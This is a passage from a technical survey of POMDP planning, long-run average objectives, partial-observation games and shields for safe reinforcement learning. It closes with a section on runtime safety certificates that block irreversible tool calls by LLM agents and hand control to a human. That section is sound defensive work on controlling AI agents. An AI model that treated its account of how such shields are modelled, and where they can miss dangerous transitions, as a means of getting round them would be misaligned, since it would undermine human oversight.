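Horák and colleagues prove that the bounds converge to within ε if all costs are positive, the agent recognises the goal on reaching it, and the goal is reachable from every state. The last condition excludes dead ends, but they point out that computing the allowed actions for each support beforehand can restore it. RTDP-Bel has no such guarantee. It rounds beliefs to save space, and its estimates may oscillate or be above or below the true cost.

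Goal-HSVI had 15 minutes per problem and RTDP-Bel had 150,000 simulated runs. Each policy was then tested on 250,000 runs of at most 2,000 steps. In the Sequencing problem, an agent that is unsure of its position has to inspect several targets in a fixed order.

| Problem | Goal-HSVI, average cost | Goal-HSVI, bounds | RTDP-Bel, average cost | RTDP-Bel, runs that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
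| Hallway | 14.4 | 12.8 to 15.0 | 64.7 | 97.5% |
| Hallway 2 | 29.2 | 13.4 to 66.4 | 356.1 | 83.5% |
| RockSample, 4 × 4 with 4 rocks | 231.0 | 229.0 to 231.0 | 230.9 | 100% |
| RockSample, 5 × 5 with 7 rocks | 336.5 | 310.8 to 336.5 | 336.3 | 100% |
| Sequencing, 3 targets | 35.4 | 27.4 to 36.7 | 1,496.7 | 25.9% |

Goal-HSVI reached the goal in every run. Its bounds were still wide on Hallway 2, so the best policy there might have an expected cost much lower than 29. The average costs for RTDP-Bel are too low wherever some runs failed, because the test stopped counting cost after 2,000 steps. If those runs would never have reached the goal, the true expected cost is infinite.

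### Later solvers

Bork, Katoen and Quatmann (2022), in *Under-Approximating Expected Total Rewards in POMDPs*, build a finite part of the belief MDP and use the value of a known policy wherever they stop exploring. Their method works when all rewards have the same sign, and it treats costs as negative rewards. For costs, it gives only an upper bound on the lowest cost. In their experiments, most bounds were within 10% of the true value.

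For some robots, updating a belief is slow because the program has to run a physics simulation for every state in the support. The method in *Lazy Heuristic Search for Solving POMDPs with Expensive-to-Compute Belief Transitions* (Saleem, Veerapaneni and Likhachev, 2025) starts with a quick cost estimate for each action and simulates only the action that has the lowest current estimate. In the two-box problem with p = 0.9, suppose the estimates are 1 for opening the left box first and 1.5 for opening the right one first. The program simulates opening the left box and gets a cost of 1.1, which is still below 1.5, so it doesn't have to simulate opening the right box. The method converges to the best policy if no estimate exceeds the true cost of its action. If the estimate for the left box were 2, above its true cost, the program would open the right box first, at a true cost of 1.9.

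*Solving Partially Observable Stochastic Shortest-Path Games*, by Tomasek, Horak and colleagues, extends the approach to an agent facing an opponent who sees everything and tries to maximize the total cost. Their algorithm solves a series of depth-limited versions of the game.

In *A Finite-State Controller Based Offline Solver for Deterministic POMDPs*, Schutz, You and colleagues (2025) consider models where only the starting state is uncertain. One example is a traveller who knows how likely each road is to be blocked, but can check a road only at one of its ends. Their program, DetMCVI, builds a policy with finite memory and reuses parts of it in different situations. Its convergence proof needs the same conditions as Goal-HSVI's, except that the goal need not be reachable from every state if the user supplies a default policy that is sure to reach it.

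On a traveller problem with about 10²³ states, DetMCVI's policies had 39 memory states on average and reached the goal in 99.7% of test runs. Policies from AO\*, an older search method, had almost 12,000 memory states and reached the goal in 72.8% of runs. In a test on maps of a real forest, with five minutes of planning for each, DetMCVI succeeded in 95% of runs and AO\* in 7%.

These experiments limited the number of steps, so the convergence guarantee did not apply. For the largest problems, the program also planned for a sample of 10,000 starting states instead of the whole support, which contained about 10²¹ states in the largest traveller problem. A policy that works from every sampled state may still fail from one that the sample left out. If even 0.3% of runs never reach the goal, the expected total cost is infinite.

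## Long-run average reward

A patrol robot or machine controller may have a task that never ends, so its total reward can grow without limit. Engineers then often use the average reward per step instead. The support alone is not a reliable basis for maximizing this average. In one small model, an agent that remembers a single bit achieves the highest possible average, but an agent that remembers only its support cannot.

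Suppose that all rewards lie between 0 and 1. The agent can maximise the expected average, or it can require almost every run to have a high average. These aims differ. If half of the runs average 1 and the other half average 0, the expected average is 0.5, although no single run has that average.

If a machine earns 0 at each step where it fails and 1 at every other step, a long-run average of 1 does not guarantee safety. The machine can fail at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on forever and still average 1. But if failure is absorbing, a run averages 1 if it never fails and 0 if it does, so the expected average equals the probability of staying safe.

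### An agent that has to alternate

Chatterjee and Chmelík describe the counterexample in *POMDPs under Probabilistic Semantics*. From a start state, the environment moves to one of six other states, each with probability 1/6. These six states look alike, and the agent does not see its rewards. Where the table gives two next states, each has probability 1/2.

| State | After action a | After action b | Reward |
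|---|---|---|---|
| X | X′ | Y | 1 |
| X′ | Y′ | X | 1 |
| Z | Y | Z′ | 1 |
| Z′ | Z | Y′ | 1 |
| Y | X or Z | X or Z | 0 |
| Y′ | X′ or Z′ | X′ or Z′ | 0 |

Each action can lead to any of the six states from at least one state, so after the first step the support always contains all six. A policy based only on the support must therefore choose between a and b with the same probabilities at every step. Always playing a and always playing b each give a long-run average reward of 0.6. Choosing each action with probability 1/2 gives 2/3, which is the best such a policy can do.

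An agent that alternates between a and b does better. If it is in X when a is next, a moves it to X′ and b moves it back to X, so it earns 1 at every step for ever. It also earns 1 at every step if it is in Z′ when a is next. If it is in X′ when a is next, a moves it to Y′, where it earns 0, and b then moves it to X′ or Z′. From Z′ it earns 1 for ever, and from X′ it goes through Y′ again. Each visit to Y or Y′ therefore gives the agent a 1/2 chance of earning 1 at every step from then on.

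| Steps since leaving the start | Next action | States in a permanent loop | Probability of being in one | Probability of reward 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | a | X, Z′ | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 1 | b | X′, Z | 0.500 | 0.333 |
| 2 | a | X, Z′ | 0.667 | 0.167 |
| 3 | b | X′, Z | 0.750 | 0.167 |
| 4 | a | X, Z′ | 0.833 | 0.083 |
| 10 | a | X, Z′ | 0.979 | 0.010 |

After leaving the start, the agent earns reward 0 on an expected 4/3 steps over the whole infinite run, so its long-run average reward is almost surely 1.

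The agent remembers only which action comes next. This is enough because its actions gradually synchronize the hidden state with its memory, even though it observes nothing useful. An agent that tracked its full belief could also tell which action should come next. After four steps, the belief gives X and Z′ a probability of 0.417 each and every other state 0.042, which indicates that the next action should be a. The support contains all six states but not their probabilities, so it loses this information.

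The same thing can happen when the agent can see its rewards. In a second version, all six states give a reward of 1, but Y and Y′ can also lead to a seventh state, which the agent recognises and which gives 0. That state can lead to any of the six, so the support again contains all six whenever the agent is in one of them. Alternating still gives an average of 1, which no policy based on the support achieves.

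### Merging memory states

If policies are restricted to finite memory, an algorithm can still decide whether an average of 1 is achievable almost surely. The hidden state and the agent's memory state together form a finite Markov chain, a random process whose next step depends only on the current pair. A run almost surely ends up in a group of *recurrent* pairs, each of which it visits in a positive fraction of the steps. If any of these pairs earned less than 1, the average would be below 1. A finite-memory policy therefore achieves an average of 1 almost surely exactly when rewards below 1 almost surely eventually stop, which is a coBüchi objective.

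Suppose that some finite-memory policy succeeds but uses a very large memory. Chatterjee and Chmelík reduce it by giving each memory state m a label with three parts:

- the states s for which the pair (s, m) is recurrent;
- the states s from which the policy succeeds almost surely if its memory state is m;
- the actions that the policy might play in m.

The construction merges all memory states with the same label and adds the current support to the memory. The new policy picks at random among the actions in its label, and then among the labels that the old policy could have moved to. With |S| states and |A| actions, the support and the first two parts of the label are each one of 2^|S| sets, and the third part is one of 2^|A| sets. The new policy therefore needs at most 2^(3|S|+|A|) memory states.

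Suppose an agent in the example counts its steps up to 1,000 before starting again, and plays a on even counts and b on odd ones. The even counts all share one label, in which X and Z′ are recurrent, and the odd counts share another, in which X′ and Z are recurrent. Merging the counts that share a label leaves two memory states, plus one for the start. The general bound for this model is about 8.4 million.

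Merging works because the first two parts of the label carry over from one step to the next. If a state is recurrent under the current label, every state that can follow it is recurrent under the next label, and the same is true of success. The new policy can also reach everything the old one could, so it almost surely reaches a recurrent pair, after which every action it might play earns a reward of 1.

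The algorithm decides whether a suitable policy exists by making the labels part of the model. The agent picks a new label after each observation. The agent loses if the label contradicts the previous one or if the agent plays an action the label rules out. It must avoid these errors and almost surely reach a hidden state that its label marks as recurrent and successful. This is a reach-avoid problem on an enlarged set of supports, and the algorithm solves it in exponential time. Deciding whether a suitable policy exists is also EXPTIME-hard, and therefore EXPTIME-complete, because almost-sure safety is a special case in which bad states are absorbing and earn 0.

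### Unlimited memory and lower thresholds

If the agent may use unlimited memory, the problem becomes undecidable. In a variant of the earlier model where an agent waits before each commitment, a wrong commitment is no longer final, because the agent can stay where it is for any number of steps and then return to the start. It earns 1 per step in the success state and 0 everywhere else, and it never learns which state it is in.

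An agent that always waits ten times and then stays for a very long time has an average reward of about 0.999. To reach 1, it can again wait i times before its i-th commitment, so that almost surely only finitely many commitments are wrong. It then stays for i times as long as the whole run so far. If the commitment was right, the average at the end of that stay is at least i/(i + 1), so the average tends to 1 as i grows. The stays grow so quickly that the first ten attempts take more than 100 million steps. No finite-memory policy can achieve an average of 1.

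As in the proof for Büchi objectives, the undecidability proof replaces the waits with a word for a probabilistic automaton. An average of 1 is then achievable almost surely if and only if the automaton accepts words with probability arbitrarily close to 1. No algorithm can decide in general whether an automaton does this.

Deciding whether the agent can achieve an average above 1/2, instead of exactly 1, is undecidable even with finite memory. In the proof, the agent alternately earns 1 and 0 while the automaton reads a word, so reading contributes an average of exactly 1/2 per step. One extra step after each word earns 1 if the automaton accepts and 0 if it rejects. Repeating a word that takes ten steps to read and is accepted with probability 0.6 gives an average of 5.6/11, or about 0.509. If the probability is 0.5, the average is exactly 0.5. The agent can therefore exceed 1/2 only if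 the automaton accepts some word with probability above 1/2, and whether such a word exists is also undecidable. When the threshold is 1, any positive frequency of low rewards is too high, so the exact frequency doesn't matter.

### Playing against an opponent

In *Energy and Mean-Payoff Games with Imperfect Information*, Degorre, Doyen and colleagues study two games in which an opponent chooses the transitions and the agent has to succeed on every run. Each transition has a whole-number weight, which may be negative. In a *mean-payoff game*, the agent tries to keep the long-run average of the weights high, for example at 0 or above. In an *energy game*, the weights are changes in a resource, such as battery charge, that must never fall below 0.

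For example, suppose the opponent secretly places the agent in state L or state R, which look alike, and the agent never leaves that state. Action a has weight 1 in L and −1 in R, and action b has the opposite weights. The support is always {L, R}. After three plays of a, the total is 3 if the state is L and −3 if it is R. The agent can guarantee an average of 0 by alternating a and b, but to tell whether it has played them equally often so far, it needs the total for each state as well as the support.

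Hunter, Pauly and colleagues (2018), in *Mean-payoff Games with Partial Observation*, therefore store a number f(q) for each possible state q. It is the lowest total of any run that ends in q and fits the agent's observations. After action a, the new number for q is

f′(q) = min over q′ of [ f(q′) + w(q′, a, q) ]

where w(q′, a, q) is the weight of the transition from q′ to q, and the minimum covers the possible states q′ that have such a transition. The lowest total is enough because all runs that end in q have the same possible futures, and the agent has to succeed on the worst of them.

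This construction is infinite because the totals can grow or fall without limit, even though there are finitely many supports. A program can sometimes stop early. If the play returns to an earlier support with no total lower than before, the agent can repeat the cycle for ever. In the example, playing a and then b brings both totals back to 0. If every total is lower, repeating the cycle loses.

When the states are visible, every cycle is one of these two kinds, so the game can end at the first repeated state, and the winner needs no memory. When states are hidden, one total may be lower while another is not, and play can continue forever without determining a winner.

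### An agent that must act less and less often

Hunter and colleagues use a small game to show that the agent may need infinite memory. The agent begins in q₁, where action a has weight 0 and action b has weight −1. When the agent plays b, the opponent can secretly move it to q₂. In q₂, a has weight −1, and b leads to a third state where every step has weight 1.

The agent must keep playing b, since otherwise it might be stuck in q₂ with an average of −1. But if it is still in q₁, every b lowers its total by 1. It should therefore play b less and less often, in the pattern ab, aab, aaab and so on. If the opponent never moves it to q₂, the average is −0.15 after ten plays of b and −0.019 after a hundred, and it tends to 0. An agent with finite memory eventually either stops playing b or plays it at some fixed rate, so the opponent can hold the agent's average below 0.

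The total for q₁ falls forever in the winning play, even though the average tends to 0. A program that waits for the totals to recover will therefore never find this policy.

### Which of these games an algorithm can solve

No algorithm can decide in general who wins a mean-payoff game with hidden states. Degorre and colleagues proved this for some definitions of the average and left open the case where the lower limit of the average must be at least 0. Hunter and colleagues proved that this case is undecidable too.

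The proof uses the totals as the memory of a simple computer with two counters. For each counter, the total is the counter's value in one hidden state and the negative of that value in another. The opponent simulates the computer and must announce whether a counter is zero. If the announcement is wrong, the agent can return to the start along a cycle whose total weight is at least 0. If the computer halts after N steps, the opponent can simulate it correctly and keep the average at or below −1/(2N). If the computer never halts, the agent can achieve an average of 0 by letting the simulation run longer each time.

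If the agent can see every weight, all runs that fit its observations have the same total, so the problem becomes an ordinary mean-payoff game whose states are supports. Hunter and colleagues also study restricted versions of the game that allow hidden weights. In the table, a "decisive" cycle is one that settles the game for the agent or the opponent as described above.

| Restriction | Memory that is enough | Checking the restriction | Deciding who wins |
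|---|---|---|---|
| One player can force a decisive cycle | finite | undecidable | decidable |
| One player can force the first repeated support to complete a decisive cycle | double exponential | exponential space | EXPTIME-complete |
| The first repeated support always completes a decisive cycle | exponential | exponential space | EXPTIME-complete |

In the first row, "decidable" means little in practice, because every decidable problem can be translated into such a game in polynomial time.

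Energy games are decidable if the initial charge is fixed. In the example with L and R, an agent with a charge of 0 loses at once, because either action might reduce the charge to −1. An agent with a charge of 1 can alternate a and b forever, because a changes the charge to either 2 or 0 and b then returns it to 1.

In general, the program records the lowest possible charge for each state. It stops when one of these charges falls below 0, or when the play returns to an earlier set of possible states with no charge lower than before. One of these must eventually happen, because any infinite sequence of equal-length lists of non-negative whole numbers contains a list that is at least as large in every position as some earlier one. This turns the energy game into a finite safety game, though it can be enormous. *The Fixed Initial Credit Problem for Partial-Observation Energy Games is Ack-complete*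 (2015) shows that the worst-case running time grows like the Ackermann function, which is faster than any fixed number of nested exponentials.

It is undecidable whether some initial charge is enough. A program can try charges of 1, 2, 3 and so on until it finds one that works, but it will run forever if none does.

### Approximating the average in revealing POMDPs

When transitions are random rather than chosen by an opponent, no algorithm can approximate the best expected average in every POMDP. Reachability is a special case, because if the goal is absorbing and has reward 1, and all other states have reward 0, the expected average is the probability of reaching the goal. Chatterjee, Saona and Ziliotto proved in 2022 that finite-memory policies can come arbitrarily close to the best average, so a program can search for better and better policies, but it may never be able to determine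 how far they are from the best.

Asadi, Chatterjee and Lurie proved in *The Complexity of Approximating the Value in Revealing POMDPs* (September 2026) that the problem is EXPTIME-complete for strongly revealing POMDPs, where every transition has some chance of revealing the new state. Such models can describe sensors that report either an exact value or nothing.

The counterexample with six identical-looking states shows how revelations help. Suppose each move reveals the new state with probability 0.05. The agent will almost surely learn at some point that it is in X, X′, Z or Z′. If it is in X, it can play a, which makes the support {X′}. Action b then leads back to {X}, so from then on the agent knows its state and earns 1 at every step. A policy based only on the support now achieves an average of 1.

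The general algorithm first finds the support end components, in which the agent can stay forever. Within the largest such components, the best average does not depend on the starting belief. To prove this, Asadi and colleagues compare two agents that start with different beliefs in the same component. The second agent waits until its state is revealed, then heads for the state revealed to the first. Once it gets there, it can copy everything the first agent does from then on. The delay lasts only finitely many steps, so it does not change the long-run average.

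The algorithm then replaces this endless behaviour with a single choice, in which the agent may commit to a particular state k. If the true state is k, the agent reaches a target with probability equal to the best average available in an end component that contains {k}. In all other cases it reaches a dead end. For example, suppose the environment reveals one of two states with equal probability, and the agent can earn an average of 0.8 from the first and 0.3 from the second. Its expected average is 0.55, which is also its probability of reaching the target if it commits to whichever state it sees. An existing algorithm for reachability in revealing POMDPs then solves the resulting problem.

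### Turning a safety question into an average

To show that exponential time is unavoidable, Asadi and colleagues start from any POMDP, revealing or not, and ask whether the agent can stay safe almost surely. They make the bad states absorbing, with a reward of 0, and give all other states a reward of 1. They then change every move from a safe state so that it has three equally likely forms:

- the original move, with the original observation;
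- the original move, with an observation that reveals the new state;
- a return to the starting state, which the agent notices.

The new model is revealing, and its best expected average is always either 1 or 0.

Suppose first that the agent can stay safe almost surely in the original model. Revealing the state can only shrink the support, and every non-empty subset of a winning support is winning. If the agent returns to the start, it can stay safe from there by assumption. It can therefore stay safe almost surely in the new model too, with a long-run average reward of 1.

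Now suppose it cannot. Then for some number of steps n and some η > 0, every policy in the original model enters a bad state within n steps with probability at least η. In the new model, a return to the start followed by original moves has probability at least 1/3ⁿ in each block of n steps. So each block carries a risk of at least η/3ⁿ, whatever the agent does. Over infinitely many blocks, the agent almost surely fails, so its average reward is 0.

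Any estimate of the average with an error below 1/2 is above 1/2 in the first case and below 1/2 in the second, so it is enough to tell the two cases apart. Approximating the average in revealing POMDPs is therefore at least as hard as deciding almost-sure safety in all POMDPs.

The estimate does not measure how likely the agent was to stay safe in the original model, because the added moves back to the start mean that any unavoidable risk eventually leads to failure. In the original four-state chain, half of the runs stay safe. With the added moves, a run enters the bad state after 15 steps on average, and the long-run average reward is 0. Without them, the same rewards would give an average of 0.5, which is the probability of staying safe.

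## Shields for learning agents that cannot see the state

A machine can fail repeatedly and still have a perfect long-run average, and discounting can make the penalty for a late crash very small. An engineer can avoid both problems by keeping safety out of the reward. The engineer first computes the winning region from belief supports, then lets the agent maximise its reward using only actions that keep it in that region. A *shield* is the filter that blocks all other actions.

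This division of labour suits reinforcement learning, in which an agent improves its policy by trial and error. Without a shield, the agent has to take a dangerous action, perhaps many times, before learning that it is dangerous.

### One shielded step

Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, combine a shield with deep reinforcement learning, where a neural network chooses the actions. Each step has four parts:

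1. The program updates the support from the last action and observation.
2. For each action, it finds every support that could come next, one for each possible observation.
3. It blocks the action if any of these supports lies outside the winning region.
4. The network chooses among the remaining actions, and the agent carries out its choice.

In the earlier model where a look reveals the state half the time, the tests give these results:

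| Current support | Action | Possible next supports | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| {s₁, s₂} | a | {goal}, {disaster} | blocked |
| {s₁, s₂} | b | {goal}, {disaster} | blocked |
| {s₁, s₂} | look | {s₁}, {s₂}, {s₁, s₂} | allowed |
| {s₁} | a | {goal} | allowed |
| {s₁} | b | {disaster} | blocked |
| {s₁} | look | {s₁} | allowed |

The program blocks an action by *masking* it, which means setting its probability to zero and rescaling the others to sum to 1. Suppose b is blocked in {s₁}, and the network gives a, b and look probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The agent then plays a with probability 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71, and looks with probability 0.29. The tests don't depend on the network, so the program can run them all before training starts.

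### Safety during training, and arrival at the goal

A shielded agent never enters a bad state if it starts in the winning region and the model correctly specifies which transitions and observations are possible. This holds from the first training step, when the network's choices are still close to random, and for any learning algorithm.

A shield alone does not guarantee that an agent reaches the goal, because the agent could keep looking forever. Carr and colleagues prove that a shielded agent reaches the goal almost surely if it is *fair*, meaning that in every state it visits infinitely often, it takes every allowed action infinitely often. An agent is fair if it always gives each allowed action at least some fixed positive probability. An agent that follows a fixed pattern may not be fair, even if the pattern uses every action, because the pattern can synchronize with changes in the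 hidden state, as it did for the alternating agent in the example with six identical-looking states.

A learning agent can also lose its fairness as it grows more confident. Suppose it plays action a in {s₁} with probability 1/4 the first time, 1/8 the second, 1/16 the third and so on. The probability that it never plays a is about 0.58. Even for a fair agent, the guarantee has no time limit, which matters because training runs usually do.

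The shield doesn't need transition probabilities, but it does need a list of what can happen. Extra transitions in the list are harmless if the only objective is safety, but they can cause problems if the agent must also reach a goal. Missing transitions are dangerous in both cases. Suppose each look reports the right state with probability 0.499, the wrong state with probability 0.001, and otherwise reports nothing, but the engineer has left the wrong reports out of the model. If the agent looks until it gets a report and then acts on it, the shield allows all its actions, and one run in 500 reaches an unsafe state.

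### Experiments with shielded learning

Carr and colleagues tested shields on six grid problems from Junges and colleagues' paper: Rocks, Refuel, Evade, Avoid, Obstacle and Intercept. In Intercept, the agent has to catch a robot before it leaves the grid. The table shows the average number of episodes with a safety violation across the six problems for REINFORCE, an algorithm that adjusts the policy after each complete episode. Training lasted 5,000 episodes.

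| Training | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Shield switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield phased out | 27 | 5 |

Without a shield, 63% of the training episodes ended in a violation. The zeros for the shielded agent follow from the theory, since the shield was built from an exact list of the possible transitions in the simulation. The last two rows, which are more informative, cover agents that began with a shield and later lost it (after 1,000 episodes in the reward curves that Carr and colleagues plot). When the shield was removed suddenly, the agent still relied on its protection. In the gradual version, the program applied the shield with a falling probability, so the agent occasionally met the penalty for a bad action and learned to avoid it. This greatly reduced violations but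 does not guarantee safety.

The shield also made learning faster on several problems, because the agent found the goal more often. In Obstacle, an agent choosing actions at random crashed after 12 steps on average. With a shield, it couldn't crash, and it reached the exit after 47 steps on average. The shield helped much less in Evade, where a random agent reached the escape door in about 1% of episodes without a shield and 8% with one. The shield rarely blocked an action in Evade, and when it did, the agent often had an equally good alternative. In one run, the shield blocked a move south, and the agent went east instead. Later the shield blocked both south and east, and the agent scanned the grid, which reduced the number of possible states.

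An agent can even learn to avoid danger instead of doing the task. In Avoid, an unshielded learner stayed in a corner that the patrols couldn't reach and earned an average reward of −100, compared with 991 for the best policy.

Carr and colleagues also gave some agents the current support as an extra input. This helped the network learn but didn't make it safe, because the support describes where the agent may be but not what its next action may cause. In Obstacle, a shielded agent without this input took about 2,000 episodes to learn what an agent with it learned quickly. Two other algorithms, DQN and DDQN, had trouble finding the best policy even with a shield. When the state was visible, REINFORCE quickly learned the best policy on all six problems without a shield, so most of the difficulty came from the hidden state.

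### Building a large shield from small ones

Computing one shield for a large model can take too long. The later method by Carr and colleagues splits the environment into parts, computes a shield for each, and allows an action only if the shield for every part that might contain the agent allows it. The table compares the computing times, with a limit of 100,000 seconds (about 28 hours).

| Problem | States in the whole model | Time, single shield | States in a part | Total time, split model |
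|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle, 10 × 10 | 101 | 598 s | 50 | 55 s |
| Obstacle, 16 × 16 | 257 | 6,314 s | 101 | 1,504 s |
| Obstacle, 20 × 20 | 401 | out of time | 145 | 1,605 s |
| Refuel, largest version | 4,609 | out of time | 1,235 | 860 s |
| Intercept, largest version | 49,235 | out of time | 10,032 | 4,601 s |

The largest model for which Carr and colleagues computed a single shield had 10,368 states, and the largest split model of known size had 49,235, about five times as many. These counts do not show the hundredfold gain in scale that they claim.

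Agents with either kind of shield had no violations. During training, 75% of runs with the split shield succeeded, compared with 90% with a single shield and 25% with none. After training, the success rate was 95% for agents with either kind of shield and 40% for unshielded agents.

The theorem behind the method guarantees that no sequence of allowed actions enters a bad state, but not that the agent will always have an allowed action. Suppose the agent can wait outside two identical-looking rooms or enter one of them at random. Only action a is safe in the first room, and only action b is safe in the second. If the outside area and the two rooms are separate parts of the model, the shield for the outside area treats both rooms as safe exits and allows the agent to enter. Once inside, the agent doesn't know which room it is in, and no action is safe in both. A single shield for the whole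 model would have kept the agent outside.

### When perception can always be wrong

The most serious practical objection to support-based shields is that they can be too restrictive when sensors are unreliable. If the engineer in the earlier example models the possibility of wrong reports, the support stays {s₁, s₂} forever, as in the tiger problem. The shield then never allows a or b, even if only one report in a million is wrong.

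*Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* reports that a support-based shield has no safe starting point in TaxiNet, a model of an aircraft that uses a camera to follow the centre line of a runway. A neural network estimates the aircraft's distance from the line and its heading. The model has 16 states, one for each combination of five distance ranges and three heading ranges, plus a failure state. In the recorded errors, the network gives the same estimates for so many different states that every reachable support contains states that require conflicting actions, so no support is winning.

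The proposed alternative allows actions that are probably safe. An engineer first works out which actions would be safe in each state if the aircraft's position were visible. The shield then allows an action only if the belief assigns a total probability of at least β to the states where that action is safe.

The belief itself is uncertain, because it depends on error rates estimated from a limited number of labelled images. The method therefore gives each rate an interval that is likely to contain the true value, and it keeps lower and upper bounds on the probability of each state. Suppose that the probability of state 1 lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and that the agent makes an observation with probability 0.7 to 0.9 in state 1 and 0.2 to 0.4 in state 2. The lowest possible new probability of state 1 is

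(0.4 × 0.7) / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) ≈ 0.54

and the highest, from the opposite extremes, is about 0.87. If an action is safe only in state 1, the shield allows it for β = 0.5 and blocks it for β = 0.6. With more states, the program finds outer bounds by linear programming. These may include some beliefs that are not really possible, which makes the shield more cautious but not less safe.

### Safety and blocking rates in TaxiNet

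The experiments compared the envelope shield with four others: one that keeps a single belief based on the estimated error rates, one that tracks a sample of 500 possible beliefs, one that uses only the latest observation, and one that uses supports. In 200 runs of 20 steps, each shield filtered the choices of a network trained without a shield. A run counted as stuck if the shield blocked every action. For each shield, the table uses the value of β that gave the fewest failures. "Typical" error rates were drawn at random from the intervals, and "adverse" ones were found by searching the intervals for rates that cause many failures.

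| Shield | Typical: failed | Typical: stuck | Typical: safe | Adverse: failed | Adverse: stuck | Adverse: safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Envelope | 25.5% | 21.5% | 53% | 27% | 34.5% | 38.5% |
| Sampled beliefs | 26.5% | 26.5% | 47% | 34.5% | 22% | 43.5% |
| Single belief | 35.5% | 15.5% | 49% | 37.5% | 14% | 48.5% |
| Latest observation | 8.5% | 91.5% | 0% | 8.5% | 91.5% | 0% |
| Supports | 9% | 91% | 0% | 3.5% | 96.5% | 0% |

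The belief-based shields let the aircraft move, but a failure rate of one in four over 20 steps is far too high for a real aircraft. A shield can't supply information that the camera never provided. With only 200 runs, the small differences between the envelope and the sampled beliefs under typical error rates could be due to chance. The single belief completed the most runs safely. With β = 0.9 and typical error rates, it completed 63% of runs safely, while 36% failed and 1% got stuck.

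The envelope shield also guarantees that the probability of staying safe for H steps is at least βᴴ, provided that the intervals contain the true error rates and a safe action never leads to danger in the next step. For β = 0.95 and 20 steps, this lower bound is 0.36, although 66% of the runs under typical rates avoided failure. To guarantee 0.95 over 20 steps, the shield would need a threshold of 0.9974 for each action and would block many more actions.

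Another option is for the perception system to output a set of states that contains the true one with high probability, and for the shield to block every action that is unsafe in any of them. This set resembles a belief support with the unlikely states removed. In a separate test with simulated camera data, such a shield failed in 12.5% of runs but got stuck in 85.5%, while the envelope failed in 32% and got stuck in 46%.

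Supports work well when each observation almost identifies the state. On CartPole, where the agent balances a pole and has 82 observations for 82 states, the support-based shield completed 98.5% of runs safely, never got stuck, and was very fast. The envelope took 83 milliseconds per decision in TaxiNet, compared with about 9 microseconds for a single belief, and was too slow to use on CartPole and the fuel problem.

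### Why acceptable risks add up

Shields that permit some risk are difficult to design even when the agent sees the state. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three stages. At each of the first two, the agent can either proceed safely or take an action that fails with probability 0.1. At the third, it cannot avoid a 0.1 risk of failure. The engineer wants the total probability of failure to be at most 0.2.

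Taking one of the optional risks gives a total risk of 1 − 0.9², or 0.19, which is acceptable, but taking both gives 1 − 0.9³, or 0.271, which is too high. Whether the shield should allow the risky action at the second stage therefore depends on what the agent did at the first, even though the current state is the same. A shield that uses only the current state can't make this distinction. The problem doesn't arise when the allowed probability is 0, because every allowed action must then carry no risk, whatever the agent did earlier.

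Heck and colleagues prove that, for limits on the probability of failure strictly between 0 and 1, no shield can in general enforce the limit and also leave every acceptable policy alone, even if it remembers the past. Their proof uses an example in which the environment moves to room 1 or room 2, each with probability 1/2, and each room offers a safe action and a fatal one. The limit is 0.5, so a policy that picks the fatal action in only one room is acceptable, but a policy that picks it in both always fails. On any single run, the shield observes the agent's choice in just one room. It must therefore either allow the fatal action in both rooms, which permits the policy that always fails, or block it in at least one, which interferes with an acceptable policy.

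They propose two simple compromises. An *optimistic* shield assumes the agent would behave as safely as possible in the situations it didn't encounter. This shield never blocks an acceptable policy, but in the example it allows the fatal action in both rooms. A *pessimistic* shield assumes the worst about those situations. It always enforces the limit and blocks the fatal action in both rooms, but in their experiments the pessimistic shield was as restrictive as one that allows only the safest actions.

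A third method builds a shield from recorded choices. It starts by allowing only the safest actions, then considers the recorded choices one at a time. It adds a choice only if the worst policy the enlarged shield allows still meets the limit. In the example, the shield allows whichever fatal action comes first in the record and blocks the other. The method can also add choices while the agent is operating, but only between runs. If it updated the shield during a run, it could allow the fatal action in room 1 on some runs and in room 2 on the others.

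In a simulated drone delivery with a crash probability limit of 0.2, an agent that ignored safety crashed with probability 0.24. A shield that allowed only the safest actions prevented all crashes but accepted only 21% of the agent's choices. A common shield that evaluates each action separately accepted every choice and left the crash probability at 0.24. The shield built from recorded choices reduced it to 0.20 and accepted 66% of the agent's choices.

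*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) avoids the conflict by making the agent commit in advance. Each state includes a risk budget, which the agent divides among the possible next states before it acts, much as in a constrained POMDP. With a budget of 0.5, it could assign 1 to room 1 and 0 to room 2, or the reverse, since both average to 0.5. The shield then has access to the plan for the room that the agent doesn't enter. The method guarantees that the limit holds during and after training if the relevant transition probabilities are known.

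Both papers assume that the agent can see the state. If it can't, these shields would need the lowest achievable risk for every belief instead of every state, which an algorithm can only approximate.

### Certificates for AI agents that use tools

*Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Baheri and Wei, October 2026) applies a shield to AI agents built on large language models. These agents act by calling tools, for instance to read, change or delete files, and some calls are irreversible. The shield comes with a certificate, an upper limit on the probability that the agent causes irreversible harm within a fixed number of calls.

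The agent's full state would be the transcript of its prompts, calls and replies, which can grow without limit. Baheri and Wei replace the transcript with a few true-or-false facts that an engineer chooses. Their file-system test uses four: whether the agent is in a protected directory, whether it can write there, whether it has confirmation for the change, and whether it has issued a destructive call. Each combination of answers is one state, so the model is finite. The HALT action hands control to a human and is always allowed.

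The engineer also lists the possible results of each call, and the program estimates their probabilities from logs. It then assumes the worst probabilities consistent with the data. For example, suppose a call made in a particular state has two possible results and appears 1,000 times in the logs, and the model has 100 such combinations of state and call. For 95% confidence in all the estimates together, the program adds about 0.064 to the observed frequency of the dangerous result. If the logs contain too few examples, the program assumes that the most dangerous result on the list is certain.

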